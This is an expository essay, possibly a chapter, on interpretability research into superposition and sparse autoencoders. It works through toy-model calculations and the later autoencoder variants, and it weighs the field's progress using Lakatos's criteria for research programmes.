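When features 1 and 3 are active together, each receives 1 − 0.809 − 0.309 = −0.118, so the network outputs zero for both. Feature 2 lies between them and receives 0.309 from each. Subtracting the bias leaves 0.309, so the network outputs a positive value for feature 2 even though it is absent.

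Trained networks make up for the weakened signal by using vectors slightly longer than 1. With a length of about 1.2 and a bias of −0.447, the network would recover feature 1 at full strength when it occurs alone. But if features 1 and 3 occurred together, both would still vanish, and the false signal would grow to 0.447.

The scheme therefore works only if features are rarely active together. If each of the five is active 5% of the time, independently of the others, two or more are active about 2% of the time. If each is active half the time, that rises to 81%.

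### How many directions fit?

A space with d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles, but for vastly more that are almost at right angles. Suppose we accept any set of directions in which the cosine between each pair stays between −ε and ε. A standard argument with random vectors shows that at least about

exp(ε²d/4)

of them fit. With ε = 0.1, that is about 22,000 directions in 4,000 dimensions and about 485 million in 8,000.

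These numbers are often a reader's first reason to believe in superposition, but they overstate what a network can use. It also has to work out from the activation vector which features are present, and each active feature adds some noise. Using results from compressed sensing, Elhage and colleagues argue that if each feature is active with a fixed probability p, the number of recoverable features grows only in proportion to d. The limit is a constant times

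d / (p ln(1/p)).

Ignoring the constant, this gives about 22 features per dimension when each feature is active 1% of the time, and about 145 when each is active 0.1% of the time. So the amount of superposition should depend heavily on how rare the features are, which is a falsifiable claim.

### Phase changes and polygons

The smallest case has two features and one dimension. Suppose the first feature has importance 1 and the second has importance I, no greater than 1. The network can ignore the second feature, with W = [1, 0], or give the two opposite directions, with W = [1, −1]. If it ignores the second feature and always outputs that feature's average value, the expected loss is

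I (p/3 − p²/4).

If the features share the dimension, the network makes no error when only one of them is active. When both are, they partly cancel, and the expected loss is

(1 + I) p²/6.

The second loss contains only p², because sharing does harm only when the features occur together. Sharing is better whenever p is below 4I/(5I + 2). This threshold is about 57% when the features are equally important and 16% when the second is a tenth as important as the first. At the threshold, the best arrangement switches abruptly between sharing and not sharing, which Elhage and colleagues call a phase change.

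*Toy Models of Superposition* uses formulas for the loss to map which arrangement of features should have the lowest loss at each combination of sparsity and importance. This map has sharp boundaries, and so does a second one made by training ten networks at each point, discarding the worst and averaging the rest. Tom McGrath of DeepMind, who replicated the experiments, solved the two-feature case exactly and found that one of the transitions is gradual. He also found an arrangement missing from the original map, in which the network gives both features nearly the same direction and confuses them. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, also replicated the experiments and found that the map looks quite different with other activation functions. The basic result held up in both replications, and in a third at OpenAI, but the details depend on the set-up.

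The geometry of larger networks surprised the team. They trained networks to store up to 400 equally important features in 30 dimensions and measured what fraction of a dimension each feature received:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)².

Here Ŵᵢ is the direction of feature i, scaled to length 1. A feature with a dimension to itself scores 1, and each member of an opposite pair scores 1/2. In the pentagon the sum is 1 + 2 × 0.309² + 2 × 0.809² = 2.5, so each feature scores 2/5. As sparsity increased, the scores clustered at particular fractions instead of falling smoothly, including 3/4 for tetrahedra, 2/3 for triangles, 1/2 for pairs and 2/5 for pentagons. Several of these shapes also solve the Thomson problem of how electrons on a sphere would arrange themselves to stay as far apart as possible. Elhage and colleagues called this almost "too elegant to be true" and suspected that some of it was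 peculiar to their toy model.

### Does it happen in real networks?

The toy experiments show that ordinary training can produce superposition, and they could have failed to show it. But Elhage and colleagues gave the toy models rare features, and fewer dimensions than features, because they believed that real networks face the same conditions. They think superposition itself is likely to carry over to real networks, but they are much less sure about the geometry found in the toy models.

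Elhage and colleagues' evidence from real networks consists of matches between their toy models and what researchers had already observed. For example, neurons in the toy models become more polysemantic as features become rarer, and InceptionV1 has a larger share of polysemantic neurons in its later layers. They suggest that later layers detect more complex features, such as floppy ears instead of edges, which are rarer. In transformers, however, neurons in the first MLP layer are often extremely polysemantic. They suggest that this layer separates the meanings of a single token, such as "die" in English and in German, and that such features are very rare.

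Both explanations are plausible, but one places the rare features late in the network and the other places them early, and Elhage and colleagues did not measure rarity in either case. They list estimating feature sparsity in real models among their open questions. Until someone measures sparsity independently, the hypothesis can accommodate either pattern.

One of the toy models also matches language models in a more specific way. Many of its neurons have a large weight for one feature and small weights for several others, so their strongest activations all indicate that one feature, while weaker ones indicate a mixture. Researchers had already found neurons in language models that seem to respond to one thing at their strongest activations but respond to other things at lower ones. Nothing suggests that anyone designed the toy model to reproduce this, so by Worrall's standard the match gives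 superposition some support, though Elhage and colleagues call it "only suggestive".

A direct test of superposition would count the features in a real network and compare that number with the network's dimensions, but this requires a definition of a feature. Elhage and colleagues worked with the idea that a feature is a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to. On this view, a real network noisily simulates a larger, imagined one in which every feature has its own neuron, which keeps the old link between features and neurons but moves it to the imagined network. They admit that the definition is slightly circular, and that it helps little with features researchers have seen only in superposition, which are the ones that matter here.

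In a 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues still describe superposition as "a hypothesis, not an established fact" for large language models. Sparse autoencoders have recovered millions of latents from such models, but they warn that dictionary methods can find interpretable features even where there is no superposition. As in the example of colours and shapes, a dictionary can also have more entries than there are basic properties.

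### Polysemantic by accident

A rival explanation of polysemantic neurons is that they arise by chance from a network's random initial weights. According to Barez and colleagues, Lecomte and colleagues showed in 2024 that this can happen even when a network has at least as many neurons as features. One neuron may happen to start out responding more strongly than any other to each of two unrelated features. Training then strengthens both connections, so the neuron ends up responding to both features.

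Such coincidences are common for the same reason shared birthdays are. If each of n features is assigned to one of m neurons at random, the expected number of pairs that share a neuron is n(n − 1)/(2m). With 100 features and 1,000 neurons, that is about five pairs.

Both explanations could be true of different neurons in one network. One could tell them apart by looking at which features share a neuron. If the sharing is accidental, the features should be unrelated, and the pairings should change when the network is retrained from different random weights. If superposition is the cause, the pairings should follow a pattern. When Elhage and colleagues gave a toy network two pairs of features that never occur together, it placed the members of each pair in opposite directions, where neither causes errors in the other. Features that always occur together ended up at right angles if there was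 room, and otherwise side by side. The table for the pentagon shows why, since neighbours that are active together are both recovered correctly. If real networks behave similarly, features that rarely coincide should share neurons more often than by chance, and should do so consistently across training runs.

Whether polysemantic neurons result from superposition or accident matters little to the hard core. If they are accidents, their features are still directions, and a researcher can still hope to separate them. Defenders of decomposability needed an explanation of the cat-and-car neuron that was compatible with their view, and either explanation is.

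### Storing features and computing with them

The pentagon network only stores its features and reads them out again. A network that simulates a larger one must also carry out the larger network's computations, using neurons that several features share. One hypothesis in neuroscience is that brain areas compute with sparse codes and compress them only to send them along a limited number of fibres. If artificial networks did the same, superposition would describe how they store features but not how their circuits compute.

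To test this, Elhage and colleagues trained a network to compute the absolute values of 100 features using 40 neurons. If each neuron serves only one feature, computing an absolute value takes two neurons, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), so the network could handle only 20 features this way. Each neuron did serve a single feature when features were dense. When each feature was active only 0.1% of the time, every neuron was highly polysemantic, and the network still computed useful approximations.

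Some neurons had an unusual arrangement of weights. A neuron might take in feature A with a weight of 2 and feature B with a weight of −½, then pass half its activation to A's output and twice its activation to B's. When A is 1, the activation is 2, so A's output correctly receives 1 but B's receives a false signal of 4. When B is −1, the activation is ½, so B's output correctly receives 1 and A's receives a false signal of only ¼. Nearly all the interference falls on B's output, and a second neuron suppresses that output whenever A would disturb it.

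"Toy Models of Superposition" shows that a network can compute in superposition, but only for absolute value, a simple function that treats each feature separately. Elhage and colleagues leave open whether this function is typical. They also could not measure how much the network gained from superposition, because making the features sparser changes the task, so the losses are not comparable. The evidence that networks compute in superposition is therefore weaker than the evidence that they store features in it, although circuits depend on computation.

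### A working assumption or a core claim?

Barez and colleagues list superposition among the field's "core hypotheses", next to the linear representation hypothesis. They use the term for hypotheses that have shaped the field's methods, whereas Lakatos's hard core consists of claims that researchers refuse to give up. Whether superposition belongs to the hard core is assessed below using Lakatos's criteria.

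The programme could do without superposition. This is a better reason to call it auxiliary than its late arrival, because hard cores form slowly. If networks turned out to have no more features than dimensions, interpretability would become easier, since each feature could have a direction at right angles to all the others. Elhage and colleagues discuss ways to train networks without superposition, and a researcher who succeeded would not have left the field. They also expect decomposability and linearity to be widespread, but expect superposition only in some representations.

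The case that superposition was later added to the hard core rests on sparse autoencoders. Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* that these grew out of a hypothesis about features that researchers first verified in a toy setting. Leask and colleagues' largest dictionary for GPT-2 Small had 128 latents per activation dimension, and they would have had little reason to train it unless they expected many more features than dimensions. When they found that latents split into smaller parts, they partly blamed the reward for sparsity and did not conclude that the network had few features.

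That is some evidence of protection on the blame test, but it comes from a single case. Dictionaries also depend on superposition less than they appear to, because a dictionary may contain understandable directions whether or not superposition is true. Superposition was researchers' reason for building large dictionaries, but they would not become useless just because superposition turned out to be false.

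On balance, superposition belongs to the protective belt of the field as a whole, although people who worked on sparse autoencoders after 2022 often took it for granted. Taking a claim for granted in daily work does not make it part of the hard core. After 1846, astronomers who calculated the orbit of Uranus assumed that Neptune existed without making its existence part of the Newtonian core. The analogy is imperfect because astronomers had seen Neptune through a telescope, while the clearest demonstrations of superposition still come from toy networks.

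## Did the field's own plan lead from neurons to sparse autoencoders?

If features are directions, and a network has more features than neurons, researchers need a way to find those directions. In 2023 many of them turned to sparse autoencoders. The origin of that choice matters under Lakatos's third sense of "ad hoc", because he credited a programme for changes that follow from its own plan and not for lucky additions. The relevant documents appeared between 2020 and 2022, so we can check what researchers intended before they knew what would work.

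### What researchers had written down

Olah and colleagues usually studied single neurons, but in March 2020 they already said that other combinations of neurons could be more useful where neurons are polysemantic. They hoped to unfold such neurons into pure features, and also mentioned training networks "to not exhibit polysemanticity in the first place", but they named no technique for either.

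*Toy Models of Superposition* was more specific in September 2022. It listed three ways out:

- "Create models without superposition."
- Leave the network as it is and find an "overcomplete basis" afterwards, meaning a set of directions that outnumber the dimensions.
- Change the network just enough to make such a basis easier to find.

The entry on overcomplete bases comes close to describing a sparse autoencoder. It calls the task a fairly standard problem in sparse coding, and a footnote states it in terms of matrices. Put the activation vectors into the rows of a matrix H, and look for matrices A and B such that

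H ≈ AB.

Each row of B is a feature direction, and each row of A gives the amount of each direction in one activation vector. Most entries of A should be zero. The Anthropic team warned that nobody would know how many rows B needs, and that the computation would be enormous for a large language model.

A simple penalty on activations had removed superposition from the toy models. The team also predicted that something similar would work in real networks, but would make them perform much worse.

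### Softmax linear units

Anthropic had started on networks with less superposition before that list appeared. In June 2022 Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, argued that avoiding superposition during training would be easier than undoing it later. They changed the activation function in the MLP layers of language models. The usual function treats each neuron separately, whereas theirs makes neurons compete:

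SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x).

Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1, with most of the total going to the largest. Multiplying each activation by its share turns the vector (4, 0, 0, 0) into about (3.8, 0, 0, 0), and (2, 2, 2, 2), which has the same length, into (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). A feature with its own neuron therefore keeps 95% of its strength, while one spread over four neurons keeps only a quarter. This creates pressure during training for features to line up with neurons.

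On its own, the new function made models perform like ordinary ones 30–50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues restored performance by adding layer normalisation, which rescales each activation vector to a standard size. They then compared ordinary and modified models at five sizes, taking 60 neurons from each model. Team members looked at the texts that activated each neuron most, without knowing which model it came from, and had a minute or two to find a single rule that covered at least 80% of the strongest activations. In models of up to 40 layers, they found one for about 35% of the ordinary neurons and about 60% of the modified ones. In the largest models, with 64 layers, the figures were 33% and 42%.

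The normalisation that restored performance also made superposition possible again. If the activation function shrinks a feature spread across several neurons, the rescaling can undo this. One member of the team sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right". After normalisation, the neuron's weak activations were much more often unrelated to those words. He did not sort the examples blind, so his expectations may have influenced the results. The team concluded that some features now had their own neurons while others were hidden in small activations, where they might be even harder to find than before.

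Elhage and colleagues called the recovery in performance "the first real (albeit circumstantial) evidence" for preferring superposition to other explanations of polysemantic neurons. The recovery is consistent with superposition, but they had originally added the normalisation to improve training, and it may have helped performance for that reason too. They later lost confidence in their measure of interpretability because their evaluators had seen only the strongest activations, which can make a polysemantic neuron look monosemantic.

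### A prediction that failed

Anthropic took the idea further by training models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This rules out superposition, but *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) reports that the neurons were still not cleanly interpretable.

They explain why with a small example. Suppose that every text contains exactly one of four equally common features, A, B, C and D, and that a different token follows each. The network has a single neuron, which is either on or off. If the neuron is on only for A, the network predicts perfectly in a quarter of cases and has to guess among three tokens in the rest, so its average loss is

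¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82.

If the neuron is on for both A and B, the network always has to guess between two tokens, and its loss is

ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

Training favours the lower loss and therefore the polysemantic neuron, although there is no superposition.

The team's 2022 prediction was therefore wrong, at least for language models trained in the usual way. Accepting worse performance does not produce clean neurons. Bricken and colleagues responded by giving up the plan to build such networks, along with the idea that removing superposition would be enough to make neurons interpretable. They did not question whether the network has separate features, although their own example gives some reason to. If the neuron is most useful when it signals "A or B", one could argue that "A or B" is the unit this network works with. Leaving the assumption of separate features unquestioned is a fairly clear case of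 the negative heuristic, but it was more than stubbornness because another approach was already on the list.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder handles an activation vector x in two steps. The first, the encoder, computes an activation for each latent in the dictionary:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ).

Here eᵢ is the pattern that latent i responds to, while b and cᵢ are learned constants. Because of the ReLU, most latents can stay silent. The second step, the decoder, rebuilds the vector from the active latents:

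x′ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ.

Each dᵢ is a direction of length 1. Training adjusts the patterns, directions and constants to minimise

‖x − x′‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ).

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total activation of the latents. The researcher chooses λ, which sets how much accuracy to give up for a shorter description.

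This example uses a two-dimensional space and a dictionary of three latents, with λ = 0.2. To keep the arithmetic simple, the constants are zero and each latent's pattern is the same as its direction. The activation vector is (−1.1, 1.7).

| Latent | Direction | Pattern · vector | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sport | (1, 0) | −1.1 | 0 |
| Law | (−0.6, 0.8) | 2.02 | 2.02 |
| Music | (−0.6, −0.8) | −0.7 | 0 |

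Only "law" is active. The decoder multiplies the "law" direction by 2.02 and gets (−1.21, 1.62), which is close to the original vector. The squared error is 0.02 and the penalty is 0.2 × 2.02 = 0.40, for a total of about 0.42.

The dictionary could also describe the vector exactly, as 2.125 parts "law" and 0.175 parts "sport". The error would be zero, but the penalty would be 0.2 × 2.3 = 0.46. Training therefore leads to the description that uses one latent and treats the small remainder as noise. This is desirable if the remainder is noise, but the autoencoder cannot determine whether it is. The penalty also makes the latents slightly too weak, because lowering the activation of "law" from 2.02 to 1.92 would reduce the total to 0.41.

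Researchers add the names in the table after training, by looking at the texts on which each latent is active.

### From invented data to Claude 3 Sonnet

Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, of the AI safety company Conjecture, ran the first test of this method in response to *Toy Models of Superposition*, about three months after it appeared. They described their results in the interim report *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* (2022). They chose twice as many random directions as there were dimensions and added up a few at a time to make each vector, so they knew which directions the autoencoder should find. Then they trained it on the vectors alone.

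The researchers had thought it plausible that an autoencoder might rebuild the vectors well from the wrong directions. To their "slight surprise", the dictionary closely matched the true directions. The match held across nearly a tenfold range of penalties and with dictionaries up to eight times larger than necessary.

When Conjecture's researchers turned to a small language model, they had no list of true directions to check against. They relied on indirect signs, such as whether dictionaries of different sizes contained the same directions, and the results looked quite different from those for the invented data. They also worried that the method might take more compute than training the language model, and wrote that building models without superposition looked increasingly attractive. One of them later judged that they had probably not trained the language-model autoencoders for long enough.

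Two fuller studies followed in the autumn of 2023. Sharkey supervised one, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024). The autoencoders' latents scored higher than neurons, or directions from other mathematical methods, when a language model tried to explain them. The September 2023 version also includes case studies in which changing a latent had a predictable effect on the output. The researchers concluded that it is possible to resolve superposition in language models with a scalable method that needs no labels.

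In the other study, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic chose a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, roughly the simplest language model that they did not understand. They trained autoencoders on 8 billion of its activation vectors, with dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 latents, and examined one with 4,096 in detail. In May 2024 Anthropic extended the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of its commercial models, using dictionaries of up to about 34 million latents. This showed that a company could afford to run the method on a large model, which Conjecture had worried about, but not how much of the model such a dictionary captures. Researchers have since modified these early autoencoder designs in many ways.

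### Ratings, interventions and a second network

Bricken and colleagues wanted to avoid the weakness of the earlier neuron ratings, so they sampled texts from the whole range of each latent's activations. One member of the team scored latents and neurons without knowing which was which. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons. The team regarded anything above 8 as quite interpretable, while a score of 0 meant that the rater could not form a hypothesis. The sample was small, at 162 latents and neurons in total, and there was only one rater. An automated test gave a smaller difference. The language model Claude used an explanation of each latent or neuron to predict whether it would make a given token more likely. Its predictions were right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

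Some latents were very specific. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the tokens in the training text but 81% of those on which one latent was active, and 98% at the latent's higher activations. The neuron that most resembled it responded to a mixture of languages. When the researchers set the latent to zero, the model became worse at predicting Arabic text, and when they held it at a high value, the model produced Arabic script. They chose to study this latent and a few others closely because the contexts these latents respond to are easy to define, so the results do not show how specific a typical latent is.

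They also trained a second transformer on the same data, starting from different random weights, and a separate dictionary on that transformer. The second dictionary also had a latent for Arabic script, and its activations had a correlation of 0.91 with those of the first dictionary's Arabic latent. Latents for DNA sequences and Hebrew matched about equally well.

Together, the dictionary's latents did not account for everything the layer does. When the team replaced the layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model kept 79% of the benefit the layer normally provides. With the largest dictionary, which had 131,072 latents, it kept 94.5%.

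### Was the move planned?

The verdicts below come from putting the four questions to the evidence, not from the sources themselves.

Researchers turned from neurons to sparse autoencoders because they could not interpret most neurons in language models. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* reports that GPT-4 could write short explanations that captured more than half of a neuron's variation for only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons in GPT-2. Anthropic had also failed to build clean networks, which gave it a second reason to switch.

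There is also good evidence of a plan, with better documentation than Lakatos had for many of Newton's intentions. Olah and colleagues hoped to unfold neurons in 2020. A 2022 paper listed three approaches, including sparse coding, before Bricken and colleagues or Conjecture's researchers had published results with it. Bricken and colleagues report that they went on to explore all three. Conjecture's researchers, who worked elsewhere, cited the 2022 paper as their motivation.

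One can object that the list was too broad to count as a plan. Once researchers had decided that superposition was the problem, they could change the network, change their description of it, or do some of both, so almost anything they did next would have been on the list. Newton's plan was more demanding, because he could tell from each model which simplification to remove next. Anthropic's researchers did have an order in mind, but they wrongly expected training without superposition to be easier.

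The objection is not decisive, because the list contained more than those headings. Its entry on overcomplete bases specified a sparse factorisation with more directions than dimensions, which followed from the theory. If features are rare and outnumber the dimensions, a good description should contain many directions and use few at a time. The theory also influenced the choice of algorithm. Stronger methods for this kind of problem existed, but Bricken and colleagues worried that these might recover features the network could not access. They preferred an autoencoder partly because it resembles an MLP layer and so should have similar capabilities.

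The method itself came from elsewhere. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage and colleagues mention sparse coding in neuroscience and a related technique, non-negative matrix factorisation. That technique goes back to chemistry in the 1970s, and researchers had already used it to find interpretable structure in transformers. Others had made word vectors sparse to give their dimensions clearer meanings. Bricken and colleagues also acknowledge earlier work that applied dictionary learning to neural network activations.

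A programme can borrow a tool without the change being ad hoc in the third sense, as long as its plan called for that kind of tool. Newtonian astronomers, for example, did not have to invent the telescope. The field's plan did call for a tool like sparse autoencoders, so the move to them was not ad hoc in this sense. But the borrowing reduces how much credit the programme can claim for the results, because people with no interest in circuits or superposition could have applied the same technique to the same activations, and some had already done so.

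### Did it predict anything new?

The most prominent result was that latents are easier to interpret than neurons. The method was designed to achieve this, so it is doubtful that the result counts as a novel fact. A defender could reply that the training objective rewards only accurate reconstruction and sparsity, not interpretability, so it was a discovery that the latents turned out to be interpretable.

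That reply is only partly right, because researchers also chose the settings. Bricken and colleagues found no single number that measured whether an autoencoder was working, so they used several guides, and the first they list is whether the latents seemed interpretable on inspection. They settled on 8 billion training examples partly because more data made the latents look "sharper". Since interpretability helped to build the method, by Worrall's test it cannot also support the method. Finding interpretable latents was not very surprising either, because sparse coding was already known to produce parts that people can understand, such as the edge-like patterns it finds in photographs.

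The interventions are better evidence. An autoencoder is trained only on activations, without information about how later parts of the network use them, so a latent that tracks Arabic script could have had no effect on the output, or an unrelated one. Bricken and colleagues pointed this out and used the latents' effects on the output as an independent check, so these effects count as novel by Worrall's standard.

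The interventions support a rather modest claim, however. A researcher could also find a direction by subtracting the average activations on other texts from the average on Arabic texts, and adding it to the activations would probably make Arabic more likely too. The interventions therefore confirm that the network uses a direction for Arabic script, as the linear representation hypothesis predicts. They do not show that the sparse dictionary has found the units in which the network computes. The dictionary's advantage over averaging is that researchers did not have to specify Arabic in advance.

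The matching latents in the second network were also not used to build the first dictionary. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether networks really consist of features, but thought such matches suggest features exist beyond individual models. Both networks had learned from the same text, so the matches could instead reflect the text. As a control, the team shuffled the trained model's weights and trained a dictionary on the result. Many of its latents responded to single tokens, and the team could make little sense of the others. This suggests that training had added structure the dictionary could find, although *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) later reported broadly similar quality scores for random and trained transformers.

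## Were the later changes to sparse autoencoders ad hoc?

Researchers soon modified sparse autoencoders. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu et al., 2025) lists thirteen variants, six with a changed architecture and seven with a changed training method. Duhem might have taken so many repairs as a sign that the idea was no longer simple enough to keep. The number would not matter to Lakatos, who would ask the four questions about each repair separately. The sources describe the failures and the repairs, but the verdicts again come from applying Lakatos's criteria.

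### Shrinkage

As the "law" latent showed, the sparsity penalty makes activations too weak, an effect that researchers call shrinkage. To see by how much, take one latent whose correct activation is 1, and call the activation that the autoencoder learns a. Training minimises

(1 − a)² + λa.

The slope of this expression is −2(1 − a) + λ, which is zero when

a = 1 − λ/2.

If the correct activation is g, the result is g − λ/2, so strong and weak features lose the same amount. With λ = 0.2, a true value of 1 becomes 0.9, a true value of 0.3 becomes 0.2, and any feature weaker than 0.1 is set to zero.

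*Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs* derives this formula and tests it on Pythia-70m, a small language model. In every layer but the last, the reconstructed vectors were on average less than 90% as long as the originals. The researchers then froze the encoder and retrained the decoder without the penalty, with an adjustable scale for each latent. This reduced the squared error by about 9% and the damage that the reconstructions did to the model's predictions by about 24%. The formula also implies that weak latents should grow by a larger factor than strong ones during retraining, and that how often a latent is active should not affect its growth. Weak latents did grow more, with a correlation of −0.71 between strength and growth, but frequent latents also grew more (a correlation of 0.79), contrary to the second prediction.

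Statisticians already knew about shrinkage from the lasso, a regression method with the same kind of penalty, and a 2009 paper had proposed re-estimating the strengths afterwards without the penalty. The forum post *Research report alternative sparsity methods for sparse* adds that the theory of sparse coding defines sparsity as the number of active entries, for which total activation is only a stand-in. Researchers used the stand-in because the number of active entries changes in whole-number jumps and so has no useful gradient for training. They could therefore have known from the outset which simplification would have to be replaced, and roughly with what, as Newton could when he treated planets as points.

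Three designs from 2024 replace the stand-in or limit its effect:

- Gated autoencoders, from Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, decide in one step which latents are active and estimate their strengths in another. The penalty applies only to the first step.
- TopK autoencoders, from *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), have no penalty. They keep the k largest activations and set the rest to zero.
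- JumpReLU autoencoders, from Rajamanoharan, Varma and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, learn a threshold for each latent. Values below it become zero and values above it stay as they are.

Suppose an encoder produces the values 2.0, 1.2, 0.3 and 0.1. An ordinary autoencoder keeps all four, and its penalty pushes them all down. A TopK autoencoder with k = 2 keeps only 2.0 and 1.2, unchanged, as does a JumpReLU autoencoder whose thresholds are all 0.5.

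If the penalty causes shrinkage, TopK dictionaries should not suffer from it. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) repeats a test of this prediction that the inventors of TopK autoencoders had proposed. The test keeps the same latents active for each vector and readjusts only their strengths to reduce the error. The ordinary autoencoder's strengths were systematically too low. Readjustment also improved the TopK autoencoder slightly, but did not change its average strength. The inventors of Gated autoencoders suspected that the penalty had distorted the learned directions as well as the strengths, so rescaling an old dictionary would not be enough. Their experiments supported this. In models of up to 7 billion parameters, Gated autoencoders needed about half as many active latents for comparable accuracy.

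These repairs followed from the plan and made predictions that came true, so they are not ad hoc in any of the three senses. But the predictions were about autoencoders, and nobody learned anything new about language models from them. The latents did not become clearly easier to understand either. Rajamanoharan and colleagues had raters judge 342 latents from two language models, in most cases without knowing which design each came from. The Gated latents scored slightly higher, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.06).

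### Splitting and absorption

When researchers enlarge a dictionary, several narrower latents often replace a single one. This is called splitting, and it can be useful. A latent for "bank" might split into one for investment banks and one for river banks. It might also be replaced by a latent that responds to the word "bank" in any context. A related problem is that a large dictionary describes Leask and colleagues' blue square with a single latent.

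Absorption, the subject of *A is for Absorption* (2024), is more harmful because it creates exceptions that a latent's label does not mention. Barez and colleagues give the example of a latent for "starts with S" that does not activate on the word "short" because a latent for that word activates instead.

A small calculation shows why training favours this. Suppose the network represents "starts with S" by a direction s and the word "short" by a direction t, where s and t are perpendicular unit vectors. The activation vector is s for "sun" and s + t for "short", which also starts with S.

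| Dictionary | Active on "sun" | Active on "short" | Total on "short" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful: s and t | S latent (1) | S latent (1), "short" latent (1) | 2 |
| Absorbing: s and (s + t)/√2 | S latent (1) | "short" latent (1.41) | 1.41 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct both vectors exactly. With λ = 0.2, the penalty on "short" is 0.40 for the faithful dictionary and 0.28 for the absorbing one, so training selects the absorbing dictionary even though its S latent does not activate on "short".

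The fixes for shrinkage do not remove this incentive. If the penalty counts active latents instead of adding up their strengths, it is 2 for the faithful dictionary and 1 for the absorbing one, a larger difference than before. In a TopK autoencoder, absorption frees one of the k active slots for another latent.

The researchers who found absorption suspected that it happens because some features occur together. In *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* they built small models in which they controlled how often features occurred together, and absorption appeared as expected. It also appeared when the features only sometimes occurred together, depending on the strength of the penalty. When the features varied in strength, the general latent sometimes activated weakly instead of not at all.

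Absorption is a more serious problem than shrinkage because the 2022 plan assumed that a sparse description would pick out the right directions. In the table above, the sparser description is the wrong one. More training does not help either. In one comparison in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), using ten times as much training data lowered a score for freedom from absorption from 0.892 to 0.809 and raised an automated interpretability score only from 0.659 to 0.671.

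The best-known repair is the Matryoshka autoencoder, which Bussmann and colleagues introduced in 2025. Its latents form nested groups, from a small one up to the whole dictionary, and each group must reconstruct the activation vector by itself. The smallest group has too few latents to devote one to "short", so its reconstruction would get worse if its S latent skipped that word. Training therefore discourages the S latent from making such exceptions.

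The 2022 list of approaches did not include this. The repair follows from the diagnosis of absorption, but it adds an assumption about how general and specific features relate, which makes it a borderline case for the third sense of "ad hoc". It implied that there would be less absorption and somewhat lower accuracy. Karvonen and colleagues found this pattern with SAEBench (2025), a set of tests for comparing autoencoders. Bussmann and colleagues designed the nesting to keep general latents general, so this result confirms that the design works but is weak evidence for anything else.

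### Unexplained error and random seeds

The dictionary as a whole is also incomplete. According to *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, autoencoders still explain only about 80% of the variation in activations. The missing part affects the model's predictions. In one early experiment, replacing a layer's activations in Pythia-70m with their reconstructions raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 25 to 40.

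Researchers who trace circuits deal with this by adding an "error node", which contains whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. The sum is then exact by definition, even if the dictionary is poor. This is ad hoc in the first sense, because it predicts nothing. But it records the failure openly, and a large contribution from the error node shows that the dictionary has missed something important. Nineteenth-century astronomers did much the same when they recorded Mercury's 43 arcseconds as unexplained.

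The other failure is that dictionaries depend on chance. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders of the same design on the same data with different random seeds, and got substantially different latents. Barez and colleagues write that often fewer than half of the latents recur, and that frequent, clear ones are the most stable. This fits with Bricken and colleagues' success in matching latents for Arabic script, Hebrew and DNA across two networks, since all three are easy to recognise. The pattern suggests that Bricken and colleagues would have had less success with rarer or vaguer latents.

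Seed dependence is a problem for the view that the latents are the network's own units, because the network was the same each time. Pooling the results of several seeds takes more computation and does not explain why they differ. A more interesting repair retrains the language model together with the autoencoder and pushes the dictionary's directions towards right angles, so that each activation vector has a unique description in terms of the dictionary. This is close to the third approach on the 2022 list, changing the network just enough to make its features easier to find, so there is a good case that it belongs to the plan. However, the explanation applies to the retrained network and not to the original.

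### Does a better trade-off mean better latents?

Most papers proposing a variant promoted it with the same kind of graph, which plots reconstruction accuracy against the number of active latents. But *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* warns that improving this trade-off is not the goal and that the measure breaks down in the limit. A large enough dictionary could give every activation vector its own latent. It would then reconstruct each vector perfectly with only one active latent, without explaining anything.

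The paper therefore also used other measures, which did not always agree. With more latents active at once, explanations based on token patterns got worse, but the dictionary got better at recovering features that the researchers expected to find. SAEBench similarly found, as Barez and colleagues summarise it, that gains in sparsity and accuracy do not reliably improve results on practical tasks. The clearest case is the Matryoshka design, which lost some accuracy but did better on absorption.

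Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested the connection directly with synthetic data. They chose 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each vector from about 20 of them. They then trained four types of autoencoder, each with the correct dictionary size and number of active latents. When all features were equally common, three of the four types explained about 67% of the variation but recovered almost none of the true directions (BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200). The fourth type, TopK, found 99.9% of them.

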